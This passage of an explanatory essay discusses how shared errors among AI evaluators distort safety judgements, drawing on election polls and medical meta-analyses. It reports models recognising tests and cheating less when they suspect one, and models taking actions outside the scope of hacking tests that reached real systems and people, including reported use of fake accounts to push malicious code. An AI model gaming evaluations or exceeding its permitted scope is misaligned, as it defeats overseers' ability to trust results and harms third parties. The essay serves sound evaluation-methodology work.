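Elections provide such cases. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level races between 1998 and 2014. The polls typically missed by 3.5 points, about twice what most of the stated margins of error implied. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the result for 88% of presidential polls but only 73% of Senate polls.

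The researchers then separated the error shared by all polls of a race from the error that varied between polls. The shared error averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. The Senate figure is about as large as the sampling error of one poll. Averaging 20 polls would cut a sampling error of 2.0 points to 0.4 but would not reduce the shared error.

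Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polling firms make similar errors because they struggle to reach the same groups and use similar rules to guess who will vote. Over all the elections, the errors favoured neither party, so the firms couldn't have corrected them by subtracting a constant.

Some of this may not be polling error, because voters can change their minds after a poll. In *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2024) let support drift from day to day, as Jackman did for Australia, and treated the election result as a single exact measurement of it. They concluded that earlier estimates of bias were too extreme by 10% for presidential races and 25% for Senate races. Reducing the shared Senate error by 25% would leave about 1.6 points, still far more than the sampling error of a large average.

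They also estimate that polls overstated support for the Democrats by about 2 points in both the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. In 2016 the race was close in the states that mattered, and Donald Trump won after *The New York Times* had given Hillary Clinton an 85% chance the day before. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of that year's increase in bias to the large number of undecided voters. In 2020 Joe Biden's lead was big enough that he won despite the error. In 2024 most final national averages had Kamala Harris narrowly ahead, but Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points. A shared error does the most harm when the estimate is close to the threshold that decides the outcome, such as half the vote in an election or a capability threshold in an AI safety evaluation.

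A shared error can also cause many mistakes at once. Suppose pooled scores put five AI models below a threshold, but each has a 30% chance of really being above it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are above is 0.2%. If one shared error accounts for all the uncertainty, the chance is 30%.

### Meta-analyses against large trials

Medical researchers sometimes run a large trial after others have pooled the small ones, which provides another check on pooling. *Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (LeLorier et al., 1997) compared 19 meta-analyses with 12 later trials of at least 1,000 patients each. Across 40 outcomes, the meta-analyses failed to predict the trial's result 35% of the time.

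A "failure" meant only that one method found a statistically significant effect and the other didn't, which can happen even when the two estimates are nearly identical. The estimates themselves differed significantly in only 5 of the 40 comparisons. A later trial may also have enrolled different patients or used a different dose, and large trials sometimes contradict one another, so a large trial is a less conclusive check than an election result.

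The same mistake is easy to make with AI evaluations. If the pooled estimate for a model is 58% and the thorough evaluator's is 62%, they fall on opposite sides of a 60% threshold. But with errors of about 3 points each, both estimates are consistent with the same true score.

### Why AI evaluators may be wrong together

Nobody has measured the shared error of AI evaluators the way Shirani-Mehr and colleagues did for polls, but some of its likely causes are known. One is that evaluators rely on the same benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that benchmark use concentrates on a few datasets. Evaluators can also share a supplier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real third-party systems during hacking tests built by the same outside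 partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. If several evaluators had used that partner's tests, the mistake could have distorted all their scores, for instance by letting models look up answers.

Another cause is the developer's control over access, since outside evaluators may all depend on the same elicitation advice and short testing period.

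The cause that worries researchers most is that models recognise tests. In Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, the 52% of samples with signs of test awareness came from a condition in which the model had reason to think that high scores might lead the company to block its release or make it unlearn the ability. OpenAI reports no such signs in the comparison versions. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. A rough formula shows how much awareness could matter:

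shared shortfall = share of runs in which the model recognises the test × drop in success in those runs

If 52% of runs are affected, scores in those runs would have to drop by 19 points to produce a shared shortfall of 10 points. Apollo found no drop close to that size, at least on those tasks.

The effect on how models behave is larger and harder to predict than the effect on what they can do. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how an agent responds to a warning or a restriction. All six behaved less safely in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring shifted the results substantially, in one direction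 if the description was right and in the other if it was wrong.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's models that found the opposite bias. When a task that tempts models to cheat included a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between the two models. If Fable 5.2 can often tell that it is in a test without being told, evaluators will all report too little cheating.

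Two evaluators can therefore agree on what happened and still disagree on what it predicts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of a UK AISI hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. Anthropic and UK AISI both investigated, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from better training, but it may not if the newer models recognised the test. Averaging the two organisations' results wouldn't settle which explanation is right.

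Test awareness is also increasing. Anthropic's reviewers found that it shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The company gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, as cheema reasonably complains. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

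Comparing a model with its predecessor is one of the better defences against shared bias, because a constant bias cancels out. This defence is weaker if the newer model recognises tests more often, because the bias then isn't constant and part of it stays in the comparison.

### When an outside reviewer agrees with the developer

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning that its models might pursue aims nobody intended, from "very low" to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Two months later, METR published an outside review of that part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which also concluded that the risk was probably low.

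These are not two independent findings, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They had little chance of finding anything the company had overlooked.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they relied much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

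Because METR and Anthropic reasoned differently, their ratings could differ for the next model, even though both were "low" in 2026. If that model is much more capable, METR's main reason for calling the risk low will be weaker, while Anthropic's arguments about training and safeguards might be unchanged. A pooled rating would not show this possible difference.

The doubt about methods also limits how reassuring the rating should be. Suppose a method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who starts with a 20% suspicion that the risk is high should lower it only to 16% after a "low" rating:

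(0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.16

A second "low" from an independent, equally weak method would lower the suspicion to 12%, while one that just repeated the first would leave it at 16%.

METR's agreement does carry some information, because METR doesn't always accept Anthropic's case. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during the publication process.

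### Pool, trust one evaluator, or publish the spread

One argument for pooling is that, for any set of scores, the squared error of the average equals the evaluators' average squared error minus the variance of their scores. In the first invented example, the true rate was 60% and the evaluators' long-run rates were 56%, 50% and 44%. Their squared errors average 124, the variance is 24, and the average score of 50% has a squared error of 100. Pooling therefore never has a larger squared error than picking an evaluator at random would have on average. It also stops people from choosing whichever evaluator suits them and reduces the influence of any single one.

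But nobody has to pick an evaluator at random. In that example, A was off by 4 points and the pool by 10. If the evidence table shows that A had more time, a larger budget and a tuned harness, that was good reason to prefer A before anyone saw a score. This is also why the choice between an average and a maximum depends on the target.

A thorough evaluator can do things that averaging can't, such as extending the budget, reading transcripts and changing the cues that reveal a test. It can also apply one method to several companies, so that differences between the companies can't come from differences between evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

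But an estimate from one team carries all of that team's mistakes. Suppose the thorough evaluator in the earlier comparison has a 10% chance of an unnoticed fault that lowers its score by another 20 points. Its typical error rises from 3.6 to 7.8 points. If each of the three pooled evaluators independently has the same risk, the pool's typical error is 5.0 points when there is no other shared bias. The pool then stays ahead until the shared shortfall reaches about 4.4 points, compared with 2.1 without the risk of faults.

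Such faults happen to capable teams. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases like the hacking incidents and still missed a set of runs with internet access. It found those runs, which contained the fourth incident, while assembling transcripts for METR. So even when the thorough evaluator's number is the best estimate, a second evaluator is worth paying for as a check.

Deep access doesn't always produce a clear answer either. In METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, much of the evidence the company redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

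If evaluators don't agree on what they are measuring, an average gives their results a precision they don't have, which is an argument for publishing the separate results without a combined figure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that opaque judgements are a poor basis for safety standards. Separate results also let readers notice patterns, such as every low score coming from a test with a small budget.

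Readers may still misinterpret the spread, because they tend to assume that the truth lies between the lowest and highest scores. With three independent evaluators and no shared bias, this is true 75% of the time. With a τ of 5, an s of 1 and a shared shortfall of 10 points, it is true only about 7% of the time.

If nobody combines the results, the decision falls to whoever reads them. *The AI Eval Political Economy* says that people who already fear a model treat an alarming result as confirmation, while sceptics dismiss it because testers set up the conditions. The essay calls for somebody to turn evaluations into a clear recommendation, perhaps through aggregation or a neutral synthesis. This seems right for a release decision, which somebody has to make. For a question like misalignment, where even the methods are disputed, the separate findings and the reasons behind them are more useful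 than an average.

### Choose by the cost of being wrong

The choice of estimate still doesn't settle whether to add protections. That also depends on the harm from missing a danger, M, compared with the harm from a false alarm, F. Adding protections has the lower expected cost when:

chance that the model is above the threshold > F ÷ (F + M)

The cutoff is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 10% if missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that repeated alarms without visible harm give people a reason to dismiss later, more serious ones, so F should include this effect as well as the harm from delay.

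Suppose three evaluators' pooled score is 54%, with a standard error of 2.9 points, and the threshold is 60%. The chance that the model is above the threshold depends heavily on how large a shortfall we assume the evaluators share. The table uses a bell curve for the remaining uncertainty and assumes no other information about the model.

| Expected shared shortfall | Corrected estimate | Chance the true rate is above 60% |
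|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 2% |
| 2 points, standard deviation 2 | 56% | 13% |
| 4 points, standard deviation 4 | 58% | 34% |
| 10 points, standard deviation 5 | 64% | 75% |

Only the last row justifies extra protections at a 50% cutoff, but every row except the first does at 10%. Leaving out the allowance is also an assumption, and it is the hardest one to defend when the evaluators used small budgets or the model recognises tests.

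A group that has to make such a decision can proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at the scores, write down the target, the threshold and how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm. Calculate the cutoff from that ratio.
2. With the scores still hidden, use the evidence table to judge which evaluator was most thorough. Time, access, budget, harness and checks on grading all count. The evaluator's reputation shouldn't count much.
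3. List what the evaluators have in common, and write down a range for the shared bias. Use measurements where they exist, such as the gain from a larger budget or the change in results when a test looks more like real use.
4. Estimate the typical error of the pool, of the most thorough evaluator and of a mixture. Use the one with the smallest error. If nobody can defend a common target or a range for the shared bias, don't combine the results.
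5. Calculate the chance of being above the threshold at both ends of the range for the shared bias. If both are on the same side of the cutoff, the decision is clear.
6. If they are on opposite sides, pay for whatever reduces the largest part of the error. With a possible shared shortfall of 4 points, b² is 16, while τ²/k is 8.3 and s²/k is 0.3. More tasks would be nearly worthless, and a better-elicited rerun would help most.
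7. If there is no time for another test and a missed danger would be much worse, add the protections provisionally and set a date for the rerun. If a false alarm would be about as bad, use the middle of the range.
8. Publish every evaluator's result next to the chosen estimate, along with the cost ratio, the allowance for shared bias and any evaluations that a company refused.

The cutoff already accounts for how much worse a missed danger is, so a group that also raises its estimate to be safe counts that harm twice. In the example, a group that expects a shortfall of 2 points and considers a missed danger four times as bad as unnecessary protections has a cutoff of 20%, so a 13% chance doesn't justify extra protections. Adding 2 more points "for safety" would raise the chance to 29% and reverse the decision without any new evidence about the model.
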